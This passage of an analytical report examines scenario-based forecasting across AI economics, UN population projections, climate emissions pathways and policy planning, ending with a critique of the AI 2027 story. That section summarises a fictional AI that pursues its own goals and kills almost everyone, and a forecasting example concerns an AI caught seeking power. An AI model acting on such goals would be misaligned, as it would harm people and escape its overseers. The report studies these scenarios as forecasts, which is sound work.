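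They drew the opposite conclusion from their own survey. Among economists forecasting growth to 2030, differences in what they expect under the same scenario account for 16.1% of the variance, while differences in the probabilities they assign to the scenarios account for 0.3%.

The ratio is so lopsided mainly because the gap in growth is small. The variance due to disagreement about the pace of AI equals the variance of the forecasters' probabilities multiplied by the squared gap. It would be largest if half the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain that it wouldn't happen. With a one-point gap, even that split would contribute only 0.25 to the variance, less than the 0.36 or so (16.1% of 2.23) that comes from their different growth forecasts.

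The result therefore doesn't show that economists agree about AI, only that their disagreement about it has little effect on their growth forecasts.

#### Merging slow and moderate

Much of the economists' disagreement about pace is over whether progress will be slow or moderate, but the decomposition merges those two scenarios. A rough calculation from the published medians and average probabilities shows that separating them raises the between-scenario share from 5.1%, which matches the paper's figure for economists, to about 8.5%.

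The comparison between pace and effects changes too, but disagreement about effects still makes more difference to the forecasts than disagreement about pace. One economist might give slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 60%, 33% and 7%, and another 17%, 63% and 20%. If both expect the median growth rate in each scenario, their overall forecasts are 2.29% and 2.64%, a difference of 0.35 percentage points. The middle half of economists' forecasts spans 1.6 points under rapid progress, from 2.9% to 4.5%, and 0.7 points under slow progress.

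The survey answers show a similar pattern. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had a median unconditional growth forecast of 2.6%, against 2.2% for the rest. When asked to assume rapid progress, the two groups gave nearly the same answers, 3.3% and 3.5%. This is one of the paper's better checks because it doesn't rely on fitted curves or on merging the scenarios.

#### Answers that the method leaves out

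Some respondents' answers imply a negative variance for the merged scenario, which is impossible, so the authors dropped them from the decomposition. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 5% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The difference between the scenarios alone gives a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 × 3² = 1.89. If her unconditional range runs from 1.4% to 4.4%, as wide as the typical economist's, its variance is only about 1.37, assuming a bell curve, which is too small to be consistent with her scenario forecasts.

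A respondent who fails this test may have made her forecast range too narrow by mistake and still mean what she said about rapid progress. Respondents are more likely to fail if they think rapid progress is fairly likely and expect it to change growth a lot, so dropping those who fail probably makes the between-scenario share too small.

This matters less for the economists' result than for the AI experts'. For growth to 2030, an appendix table puts the dropped share at 7% of economists, 22% of AI experts and 38% of the public. (The main text gives 11% to 21% for economists across all outcomes, which doesn't match the table's 6% to 16%.)

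The analysis also caps growth forecasts at 10% so that a few extreme ones don't dominate the variance. The cap shrinks the gap between scenarios for anyone who expects rapid progress to push growth above 10%. It also reduces disagreement within the rapid scenario, so it could make the pace of progress look either more or less important relative to its effects.

#### Different worlds under one name

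Two people who both assume "rapid progress" may also picture different AI, for example with better or worse robots. Even if they agree about the robots, one may picture AI that only just fits "rapid" better than "moderate", while the other pictures AI far beyond that point. Their growth forecasts will differ, and the decomposition will count this as disagreement about economic effects.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is limited. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This suggests that they pictured similar kinds of worlds, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed on how far AI had advanced, which a respondent might never mention.

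About 23% of the economists expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid progress. In the same scenario, this group's median forecast for participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% for the others. These economists may believe that a given AI system will transform the economy more than the others expect. Or they may be imagining a more powerful system, which would also raise growth and put more people out of work.

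#### Disagreement that isn't about AI

Economists can disagree about growth in a given scenario for reasons unrelated to AI, such as immigration, trade policy or the chance of a recession. The decomposition can't separate such disagreements from those about what AI will do. Of the 16.1% that comes from different forecasts for the same scenario, 10.5 percentage points arise under slow or moderate progress and 5.6 under rapid progress. The paper's abstract nevertheless attributes the disagreement mainly to beliefs about "highly capable AI systems".

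The variance between economists' average forecasts is about 0.89 under rapid progress and 0.27 under the merged scenario. If none of the 0.27 is about AI, which is surely too strict an assumption, and the same amount of unrelated disagreement exists under rapid progress, then the extra disagreement under rapid progress contributes 0.14 × (0.89 − 0.27) = 0.09, or 4% of the total variance. This rough estimate is still far more than the 0.3% due to different probabilities of rapid progress, but the ratio falls from over 50 to about 13. Separating slow from moderate progress would reduce the ratio further.

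For 2050 the conclusion is weaker, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. Two economists may both expect moderate progress to 2030, but one may expect it to stop there while the other expects AI to outperform everyone by 2040. Their growth forecasts for 2050 would differ because they disagree about AI, but the decomposition would again count the difference as a disagreement about economics. The between-scenario share for 2050 is therefore a poor measure of how much the pace of AI matters over 25 years. To measure that, a survey would need scenarios that continue to 2050.

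#### Could both sides be right?

Cunningham also looked at different people from those in the survey. The published forecasts he used include views far from the typical respondent's, and Karger and colleagues accept that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme expectations about AI.

A few such people can change the result. Suppose five members of a panel of 100 are certain AI will go far beyond the rapid scenario and expect growth of 20% a year, while the other 95 answer like the economists in the survey. Without a cap on growth, the total variance rises from about 2.2 to 17. Nearly all of the increase comes from the five, even though they might agree with everyone else about how AI of any given ability would affect the economy.

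On the survey form, though, those five could only choose "rapid" and write down 20%. About 10 units of the added variance would count as disagreement about growth within the rapid scenario, and only about 4.5 as differences between scenarios. If the survey had a fourth scenario for the AI that the five expect, most of the variance would lie between scenarios, and the same panel's answers would support Cunningham. Karger and colleagues are probably right that, among the economists surveyed, beliefs about AI's effects matter more to forecasts of growth to 2030 than beliefs about its pace. Their three scenarios can't show whether this is also true of the disagreement between those economists and people who expect far more powerful AI.

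## What have population and climate scenarios shown about spread?

AI scenarios are too new to show how people use sets of scenarios over decades. Demographers and climate scientists have published low, middle and high scenarios for much longer. Demographers eventually added probabilities to theirs, but the scientists who design scenarios for climate models still decline to do so.

### Half a child per woman

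The United Nations (UN) has published population projections since 1951 and now updates them every two years. Demographers start with the number of people of each age, add births and immigrants, subtract deaths and emigrants, and repeat this for the next period. The hard part is predicting the rates of birth, death and migration, especially how many children women will have.

In *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014) describe how UN analysts traditionally projected fertility. For each country's medium projection, analysts chose one of three preset patterns of falling fertility. They then made high and low variants by adding or subtracting half a child per woman in every future period. Raftery and colleagues write that these variants have "no probabilistic interpretation", so a user can't tell whether the chance of an outcome outside their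 range is 50% or 1%.

The half-child difference in fertility changes population little at first but a great deal later. In the UN's 2024 edition, the medium variant has 8.5 billion people in 2030 and peaks at 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The high variant has 8.7 billion in 2030 and 14.4 billion in 2100, according to Population Connection's *UN population scenarios*. The group calls the high variant unrealistic because it assumes that fertility jumps immediately.

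For a single country, the band can be about right. In Egypt, the high and low fertility variants were close to the limits of an 80% interval that Raftery and colleagues calculated. But the band is probably too wide when the UN adds countries together. The world's high variant is the sum of every country's high variant, so it assumes that women everywhere have half a child more than expected at the same time. Fertility will probably turn out higher than expected in some countries and lower in others, and these errors will partly cancel.

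Suppose there are 100 countries, and each has an 80% interval that extends 10 million people above and below its medium projection. If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval for their total population depends on how closely the errors move together:

| Correlation between countries' errors | 80% interval around the total |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | ±100 million |
| 0.2 | ±456 million |
| 1 (always the same) | ±1,000 million |

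Adding up the variants always gives the last row, however weakly the countries' errors are related.

*Getting family planning and population back on track* gives the UN's low and high variants for world population in 2100 as 6.8 billion and 16.6 billion, a gap of 9.8 billion. The UN's first official probabilistic projections, from 2014, gave an 80% interval of 9.6 to 12.3 billion for the same year, a width of 2.7 billion. The variants were further apart even though they left out some of the uncertainty, since they changed fertility and kept life expectancy the same.

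### What the probabilities added

*Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (Ševčíková, Li and colleagues, 2015) explains how the UN produced the 2014 figures. A statistical model generates many possible paths for each country's fertility and life expectancy, and standard population accounting turns each path into a population. The version that Raftery and colleagues describe has 2,000 paths per country, so an 80% interval contains the middle 1,600 results. For Egypt in 2100, that interval runs from 96 to 184 million people.

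The researchers also tested the model by fitting it to data from 1950 to 1990 and projecting the next 20 years for 159 countries. The intervals contained about as many of the actual outcomes as they should have. The half-child variants cannot be tested this way because they don't state how likely outcomes are to fall within their range.

Probabilities did not remove the need for judgment. The model assumed that fertility in countries where it had fallen very low would drift back towards 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population stable:

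Expected fertility in five years = 2.1 + 0.89 × (fertility now − 2.1)

A country averaging 1.5 children per woman would be expected to reach about 1.57 in five years and keep rising. The demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu objected that this assumption came largely from European experience and did not suit five East Asian economies. Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the criticism, but they tried a version that estimated a separate long-run level for each country. Singapore's long-run level fell from 2.1 to 1.5, while the projections for most of the other 20 countries in the test hardly changed.

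Stated probabilities can also change quickly. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The projected population for 2100 fell by only 6% over that decade. A small change in the projection can move the probability a lot when the expected peak is close to the end of the century. Lutz and Samir (2010), in *Dimensions of global population projections*, cite a 2001 article that had already put the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80–90%. Demographers could at least look for the assumption behind such a large disagreement, and Lutz and Samir thought it was mainly long-term fertility.

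Many users of population projections still quote only the medium variant. *Human population growth and the demographic transition* used it alone "to simplify the presentation of results", and Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and the UN's 2024 Population Projections* calls it the UN's "most likely projection". That description is fair for the UN's newer projections, because the medium fertility figures now come from the middle of the model's simulated paths. The description had less support when analysts picked each country's fertility pattern from a list of three.

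### Should emissions scenarios have probabilities?

Climate scientists also argued about this in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had published a set of emissions scenarios without saying how likely each one was. The climatologist Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, that the world could not combat global warming without first assessing how likely it was.

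A city planning a sea wall illustrates his case. It might need a one-metre wall under a middle scenario and a two-metre wall under the highest. The extra metre may be a waste if the highest scenario has a 1% chance, but leaving it out would be reckless if the chance is 30%. The city can't choose between the walls from the scenarios alone, and its engineers are less qualified to guess the odds than the people who wrote the scenarios.

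Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely. One good reason not to guess is that future emissions depend on decisions people have yet to make, some of which will be responses to the scenarios. If scientists announced a 70% chance of very high emissions, governments might act to prevent them. Another is that there is no record of similar centuries from which to work out how often emissions quadruple.

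Despite the refusal, scientists who wanted a probability distribution for warming sometimes gave all the emissions scenarios equal weight. Suppose three scenarios lead to warming of 2, 3 and 4°C. Their average is 3°C. If the authors add a fourth scenario that leads to 5°C, the average rises to 3.5°C, although nobody has learned anything about emissions or the climate. Schneider's opponents were right that any probabilities would be subjective, but equal weights are subjective too, and they depend on how many scenarios the authors happened to write.

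### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The best-known scenario in climate research is RCP8.5. "RCP" stands for representative concentration pathway, and 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on a climate scientists' blog, traces it to 2007. The IPCC wanted scenarios that spanned the existing literature, but the researchers who model energy and the economy had no time to develop new ones. They chose a few pathways that together covered 99% of published scenarios, so that climate modellers could begin work, and postponed the accounts of how society might produce those emissions.

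RCP8.5 was the top of that range of published scenarios, so its level depended on what earlier researchers had found interesting enough to model. A high pathway was also useful for studying the climate itself, because the effects of large emissions are easier to distinguish from natural variation.

Researchers and journalists then began to call RCP8.5 "business as usual". According to *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019), a sizeable share of recent climate impact studies had used RCP8.5, and the label suggested that it was the likely outcome without a concerted effort to cut emissions. The label can also mean only that a scenario contains no climate policy. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes two senior scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, who in 2021 defended the label on that ground as "100% accurate". However, a world without climate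 policy could follow many paths, depending on the price of coal, population growth and much else, and RCP8.5 was one of the most extreme.

In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop treating the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They wrote that it was meant to explore "an unlikely high-risk future" and that it required coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century.

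The replies were mixed. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied on an earlier Hausfather article that made a similar argument. This is a reason to worry about how people will use the criticism, but it doesn't make RCP8.5 more likely. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought the change "not very substantive".

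Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that the scenario agreed with total past emissions to within 1% and was the best match for emissions to mid-century under current and stated policies. Critics replied that, by the same method, two lower-emissions scenarios from a newer set matched near-term emissions much better.

Close agreement over a few years is a weak test of a scenario that runs to 2100. If emissions grow by 1% a year in one scenario and 2% in another, their cumulative emissions differ by only 7% after 15 years. After 95 years, annual emissions in the faster scenario are about two and a half times as high.

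### The newest climate scenarios

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues described seven new scenarios for the climate models that will inform the next IPCC report, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had become "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. The new High scenario is meant to be "as high as plausible" and assumes that governments roll back existing climate policies. The Medium scenario assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025. The low end of the range also changed, because actual emissions in the 2020s had already exceeded many of the earlier low pathways.

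Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities because, they say, the necessary judgments "are not widely shared across the community". But they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect people to consider the scenarios at the edges less likely than those in the middle. This brings them somewhat closer to Schneider's position, and users can at least tell that High is not their default.

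Experts still disagree about how high "as high as plausible" is. In a comment on the draft quoted by AEI, a US think tank, the climate scientist Jean-François Lamarque thought the High scenario still looked much like RCP8.5. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) reports that by July the final version had less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5. The energy analyst Michael Liebreich, quoted in Revkin's *The Old Worst-Case CO₂ Emissions Track Has Long Been History*, argues that RCP8.5 was implausible from the start. If he is right, the lower ceiling partly corrects an old mistake and is weaker evidence that the outlook has improved.

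Demographers can settle the population part of such disputes more easily. AEI points out that SSP3-7.0, another high scenario in the previous set, assumed a population approaching 13 billion in 2100. That is above the UN's 80% interval from 2014, so a critic can say roughly how unusual the assumption is. There was no comparable interval for coal use.

The range of scenarios is also narrower than the range of possible warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect the seven scenarios to lead to between about 1.5 and almost 3.5°C of warming by 2100. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could exceed 4°C, because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond to a given amount of emissions. The economic study of AI also had uncertainty within each scenario, which accounted for most of its uncertainty about growth.

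Readers misunderstood the change in several ways. Hausfather, Peters and Forster report in *On the death of RCP8.5* that President Trump announced that the IPCC's projections had been "WRONG". The designers of RCP8.5 had not meant it as a prediction, though many of its users had treated it as one. Pielke wrote that implausible scenarios describe "impossible futures", a much stronger claim than Van Vuuren and colleagues made. In September 2026, a newspaper article that Hausfather himself co-wrote called the new scenarios "forecasts", and Pielke (2026) rightly objected to the word in *Fool Us Once*.

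### What carries over to AI

The OECD, the UK government and the Anthropic Institute all published AI scenarios without probabilities, so readers who need probabilities have to supply their own. Equal weights would be especially bad for the UK set. They would give the lowest level of capability a 40% chance and the highest 20%, only because officials wrote two scenarios for the lowest level and one for the highest. Equal weights on the OECD's four scenarios would give stagnation a 25% chance, and no expert proposed any of these figures.

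Readers may also assume the middle scenario is the most likely, as many do with the UN's medium variant and as the camera experiment suggests. This assumption has some support in the Forecasting Research Institute's set, because most groups of respondents gave moderate progress the highest probability. There is no such evidence for the UK's two middle scenarios.

An extreme AI scenario could come to be treated as the default, as RCP8.5 was. UK officials left intervention by the UK government out of all five of their AI scenarios, much as RCP8.5 left out climate policy. A campaigner could therefore present "Take-Off" as what will happen unless ministers act, although the other four scenarios leave out intervention too.

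A low-end scenario can also serve as the baseline, as the slow one did in the economic study's estimate of AI's effect on labour force participation. Liebreich complains of a similar practice in US climate assessments, which measured the benefits of cutting emissions by comparing RCP8.5 with the much lower RCP4.5. In both cases, the size of the estimated effect depends on which scenario is the baseline.

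The UN's problem with adding up countries also applies to AI scenarios. In the rapid scenario, research, software, creative work, errands and robotics all advance quickly, just as every country has high fertility in the UN's high variant. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the five domains a 20% chance of reaching the rapid level. The chance that all five reach it is 20% if they always move together, but only 0.03% if they are independent. A planner who takes the scenario literally may be preparing for something far less likely than rapid progress in any one domain.

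The comparison with population fails because AI researchers have much less data. Raftery and colleagues had up to 12 five-year periods for most countries, and they could use what had happened in one country to estimate what might happen in another. Population also changes through a stable process. Most of the women who will give birth in the next 15 years are already alive, and demographers know how many there are. AI has a single, short history, so researchers can't test a model of AI progress on 159 separate examples, and one new method or a government ban could break a trend.

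Probabilities for AI scenarios must therefore come mostly from expert judgment. Demographers have also used expert judgment, and Raftery and colleagues caution that the resulting ranges depend on the experts' ability to state probabilities, which "may or may not be accurate". Emissions scenarios are a closer parallel to AI scenarios, since both depend on technology, investment and policy. But climate scientists can use tested physics to estimate temperature from emissions, while economists have no equally reliable way to estimate growth from AI capabilities.

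## How are AI scenarios used in planning, and can they be checked?

A planner using scenarios to choose between policies lists the options, works out how each would fare in every scenario, drops those that do unacceptably badly in any, and decides which early signs would make her change course. The UK government recommends its 2030 scenarios for this kind of stress-testing, as well as for contingency plans and early warnings. The scenarios are broad, so officials encourage each policy team to work out the details for its own field by asking "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?"

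### Testing a retraining programme

A labour ministry would face very different job markets in the UK scenarios. In Slow Burn, job losses mostly affect junior and routine roles, and people who change careers often accept much lower pay. In Augmented Growth, some people lose their jobs but many new roles appear. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers, and new roles are scarcer.

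Suppose the ministry is deciding how many retraining places to fund, using these invented figures:

- A place costs £4,000 if the ministry creates it now, whether or not anyone fills it. A place added later costs £8,000, because colleges must find staff and rooms at short notice.
- A filled place brings £10,000 in benefits, or £6,000 in Transformation Economy, where fewer retrained workers find jobs.
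- The number of people who want a place is 80,000 in Slow Burn, 150,000 in Augmented Growth and 300,000 in Transformation Economy. In a stagnation scenario, it is 20,000.

The table gives the net benefit in millions of pounds. For example, 120,000 places in Slow Burn would bring £800 million in benefits (80,000 × £10,000) and cost £480 million (120,000 × £4,000), for a net benefit of £320 million.

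| Option | Slow Burn | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 places now | 320 | 720 | 240 | −280 |
| 20,000 places now | 120 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 20,000 now, up to 100,000 more if needed | 240 | 320 | 40 | 120 |

Without the stagnation column, the ministry's decision would be easy, because the large programme does best in the other three scenarios. But under stagnation, the large programme could lose £280 million. If the ministry won't accept a loss in any scenario, it should choose the flexible programme, which never does worse than the small one.

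None of the five UK scenarios describes stagnation, so a department that used only the official set could make this mistake. The department could add the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario to avoid it, since the guidance encourages teams to develop their own narratives.

However, if the ministry rejects every option that does badly in any scenario, anyone could block a large investment by adding a bleak enough scenario. The ministry therefore has to decide which scenarios are likely enough to count, which is a rough judgment of probability even if nobody writes down a number.

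The judgment can be rough, because the ministry only needs to know whether the chance of stagnation is above or below a threshold. Suppose it considers only Slow Burn and stagnation possible. The large programme beats the flexible one by £80 million in Slow Burn and trails it by £400 million under stagnation, so it is better on average if stagnation has less than a one-in-six chance. If the alternative to stagnation is Augmented Growth, the threshold rises to one in two.

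#### Choosing the warning signs

The flexible programme depends on the ministry knowing when to expand it. Rising redundancies alone are not enough to show this. In Transformation Economy, more people need help than in any other scenario, yet each extra place would cost £8,000 and bring only £6,000. The ministry should therefore also track how many retrained workers find jobs and, if few do, perhaps spend the money on income support instead.

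Signs of which scenario is unfolding may also come late. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows only after 2028, while in Transformation Economy AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029. The two futures could look much alike until 2028, which would leave the ministry a year or so to react. If colleges need two years to add places, the flexible programme could not expand in time and would in practice be the same as the small one.

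The UK government says the world could move from one scenario to another, so the ministry also should not treat any one sign as final evidence of which scenario it is in. The government adds that slow progress to 2030 could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

A single success story such as Wack's is weak evidence that scenario planning improves decisions. A ministry that funded 120,000 places would look wise if Augmented Growth occurred, whether or not it had considered stagnation. To tell good planning from luck, researchers need to compare many decisions with those of a group that planned in some other way.

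AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a test of a related skill, a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of mostly geopolitical events, generally between a month and a year ahead. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained its forecasters for less than an hour a year. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, it taught them either to reason with probabilities or to develop scenarios. He says there is limited evidence that teaching people to overcome their biases improves their decisions, but calls this training a rare exception.

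This is mildly encouraging for scenario planners, but the forecasters were predicting events within a year, and the tournament measured the accuracy of their probabilities, not whether a government with five written scenarios for 2030 chooses better policies. Detailed scenarios can inflate probability estimates, as they did in Tetlock's experiments, so a department that wants both estimates and a scenario workshop might do well to collect the estimates first.

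### Attaching forecasting questions to scenarios

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining scenarios with probabilities. Each scenario describes a possible future and comes with a cluster of questions about nearer events that would make it more or less likely. As forecasters update their answers, policymakers would receive "regular updates as to which one is likely to emerge" (quoted in Good Judgment, *A Better Crystal Ball*).

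The UK government is more sceptical. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it says nobody can resolve by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. No dataset gives the probability of Take-Off, but new data can still make either Take-Off or stagnation more plausible than the other, because AI should look different in 2028 depending on which one the world is heading for.

Suppose a department considers Slow Burn and Take-Off equally likely and ignores the other scenarios. It asks forecasters whether AI will reliably complete month-long software projects by the end of 2027. They give this an 80% chance if the world is heading for Take-Off and 20% if it is heading for Slow Burn. If AI meets that deadline, the probability of Take-Off rises from 50% to 80%. If the forecasters had said 60% and 50%, it would rise only to about 55%, so the question would do little to help the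 department tell the two scenarios apart.

Three independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first, would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or more than 98%. But three coding benchmarks would tend to rise together, so the odds might stay close to 4 to 1. A useful cluster of questions therefore needs to cover different things, such as chip supply, business adoption and robotics.

In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman turn the idea into a procedure for RAND and Metaculus. Planners identify the forces that would drive each scenario and the signals that would reveal those forces, then write forecasting questions about the signals. They keep the questions with a high value of information, meaning those whose answers would be most useful. They use the forecasts and the reasons behind them to revise the scenarios, and they reconsider their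 assumptions when an answer surprises them. For the labour ministry, it would be valuable to ask what share of retrained workers find jobs, because the answer could change the decision to expand.

#### AI Pathways

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, tried a version of this at a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 based on two uncertainties. One was how suddenly AI would advance and whether one developer or many would lead. The other was whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete. Experts then identified the developments most likely to lead to each scenario, ranked them, and listed US policies and agreements between AI companies that might affect the top 20 or so.

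The organisers had to define vague terms so that their questions could be checked later. A developer counted as being at the forefront of transformative AI if it had trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the first such system. A disaster counted as a "moderate catastrophe" if a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council publicly expressed concern about it. The second definition can be checked, but whether a disaster meets it depends partly on how readily officials comment.

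The questions also let participants compare policies. In one comparison about controls on AI hardware, they gave chances of 51% and 68% that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030. Such a comparison gives a policymaker more information than a scenario alone. But only about 20 people attended, and on average five or six answered each question, so one person can shift the median by several points. Metaculus itself rated the forecasts' resilience as low to moderate.

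One group also wrote a detailed story for its scenario, in which governments agree to pause AI development. The story was about right in having OpenAI develop GPT-5 in mid-2025, but badly wrong in placing China at least five years behind and unable to match GPT-4. It was an illustration rather than a forecast, but a planner in 2026 would have to change the part about China before using its path to a pause.

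#### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute started with an outcome and looked for the events that would best help predict it. For *Conditional Trees*, it asked experts to build simplified networks of questions, in which the answer to one changes the probabilities of those that follow. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters.

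Suppose an expert gives an AI catastrophe this century a 10% chance. She also gives a 20% chance that an AI system will be caught seeking power before 2030. She would raise her probability of catastrophe to 30% if that happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Her overall probability is still 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, but she now has an event to watch for.

The formula for between-scenario variance can measure how informative the event is. Here it gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 25² = 100. Suppose another event has an even chance of happening, and her answer would be 9% or 11%, depending on whether it happened. The formula then gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1. The second event is more uncertain, but learning whether it happened would barely change her estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

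The experts' questions included whether AI would cause "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 and whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until then. In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten questions from the project to other forecasters. The series runs until 2100, so some answers may arrive too late to help with planning. An early question can also be a poor warning sign if the experts misjudged how strongly the event is connected to catastrophe, and checking whether the event happened wouldn't reveal that mistake.

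### AI 2027 as a single detailed story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one path in detail instead of a range of scenarios. In the story, the leading US company automates most coding in early 2027, China steals its model, and AI improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities within about a year. The company then finds signs that its AI is pursuing its own goals. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design.

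In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained why it was written as a story. He thought people often discussed an AI takeover without working through how it would happen. A concrete story gives critics specific steps to dispute, and more people will finish it than an abstract argument. Lifland and his co-authors wrote the second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were.

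Writing the story also revealed a gap in their thinking. They tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. This shows only the limits of what they could imagine governments doing, but they learned from it which problem to work on.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on trends, wargames, experts' comments and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. When they began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AI of this kind was 2027. By the time they published in April 2025, his median had moved later. They kept 2027 in the story and its title, partly because changing the dates would have taken a lot of work and partly because most of them still regarded it as about the most likely single year.

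#### Why an unlikely story can follow a likely trend

Suppose a story contains 20 details, each with an 80% chance of being right if all the earlier ones are. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Some details in *AI 2027* were much less likely than 80%. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that the AI develops a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Lifland pointed out that choosing the most likely event at every step makes a story too uneventful. He gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chose the likelier option would never include such an event, but the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%. A realistic story should therefore probably contain a surprise, even though whichever surprise the writer chooses will almost certainly be wrong.

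Many possible stories share the same speed of progress, even if their specific events differ. In *AI 2027*, another company could lead, or China could steal nothing, and AI could still automate coding in the same month. Readers can reasonably dismiss the scenario's details and take its dates seriously, or the reverse.

*AI 2027* drew attention partly because of an earlier story's reputation. In 2021 Kokotajlo published an account of the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls strikingly accurate. The account predicted US limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI success at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, is a co-author of *AI 2027*, and people remember successful stories more than failed ones, so this record is only modest evidence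 for the new story.

### Grading the story's pace

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. The project, which employs several of AI 2027's authors, estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, if the scenario has a quantity doubling in 12 months and it takes 16, the pace is 12/16, or 75%.

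The score of 0.65 can be used to revise the story's dates. In the story, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, or about December 2027 to May 2029. The project reached the same range, then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

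#### What the average hides

Some predictions were much more accurate than others. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation did not reach $500 billion until October 2025, four months later than predicted. One co-author explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that an 80% score for the financial predictions averaged revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, and valuation, which was behind.

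The headline score also depends on the method of averaging. The project averaged the categories and got 58–66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of them concerned computing power. For example, if those seven were exactly on pace (100%) and the other eight, two in each of four categories, were at 55%, the average would be 76% across predictions but 64% across categories. The project averaged by category because it considers computing power a less central sign of progress, but someone who disagreed could report a much higher score from the same data.

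The score for the length of coding tasks depended on which prediction the project graded. Progress was 66% as fast as on the graph the project originally published, which contained an error, and 104% as fast as on a corrected curve from the same model.

The lowest score was for AI's effect on the speed of AI research, known as uplift. The project had revised its estimate of the starting point, partly because a METR experiment found that AI tools slowed down experienced programmers in early 2025. Suppose the story has AI research running 1.3 times as fast as it would without AI at the start and 1.5 times as fast a year later. If the true figures turn out to be 1.1 and 1.3, uplift has grown by the predicted 0.2 but has only reached the story's starting point, so it seems to have made no progress when compared with the original prediction.

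The project judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some were easy to get right. For example, it acknowledged that its account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true at publication. Other claims are hard to grade. A reader commenting on a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can measure a model's true alignment the way they can measure a test score.

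The main limitation of a pace score is its assumption that events are following the scenario's path, only faster or slower. Kokotajlo's method includes a check for whether events are "veering off in a different direction", but that check is a judgment and doesn't affect the percentage. If AI became superb at coding and then stopped improving at everything else, several of the scenario's measures could still look close to schedule.

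#### Was everyone else closer?

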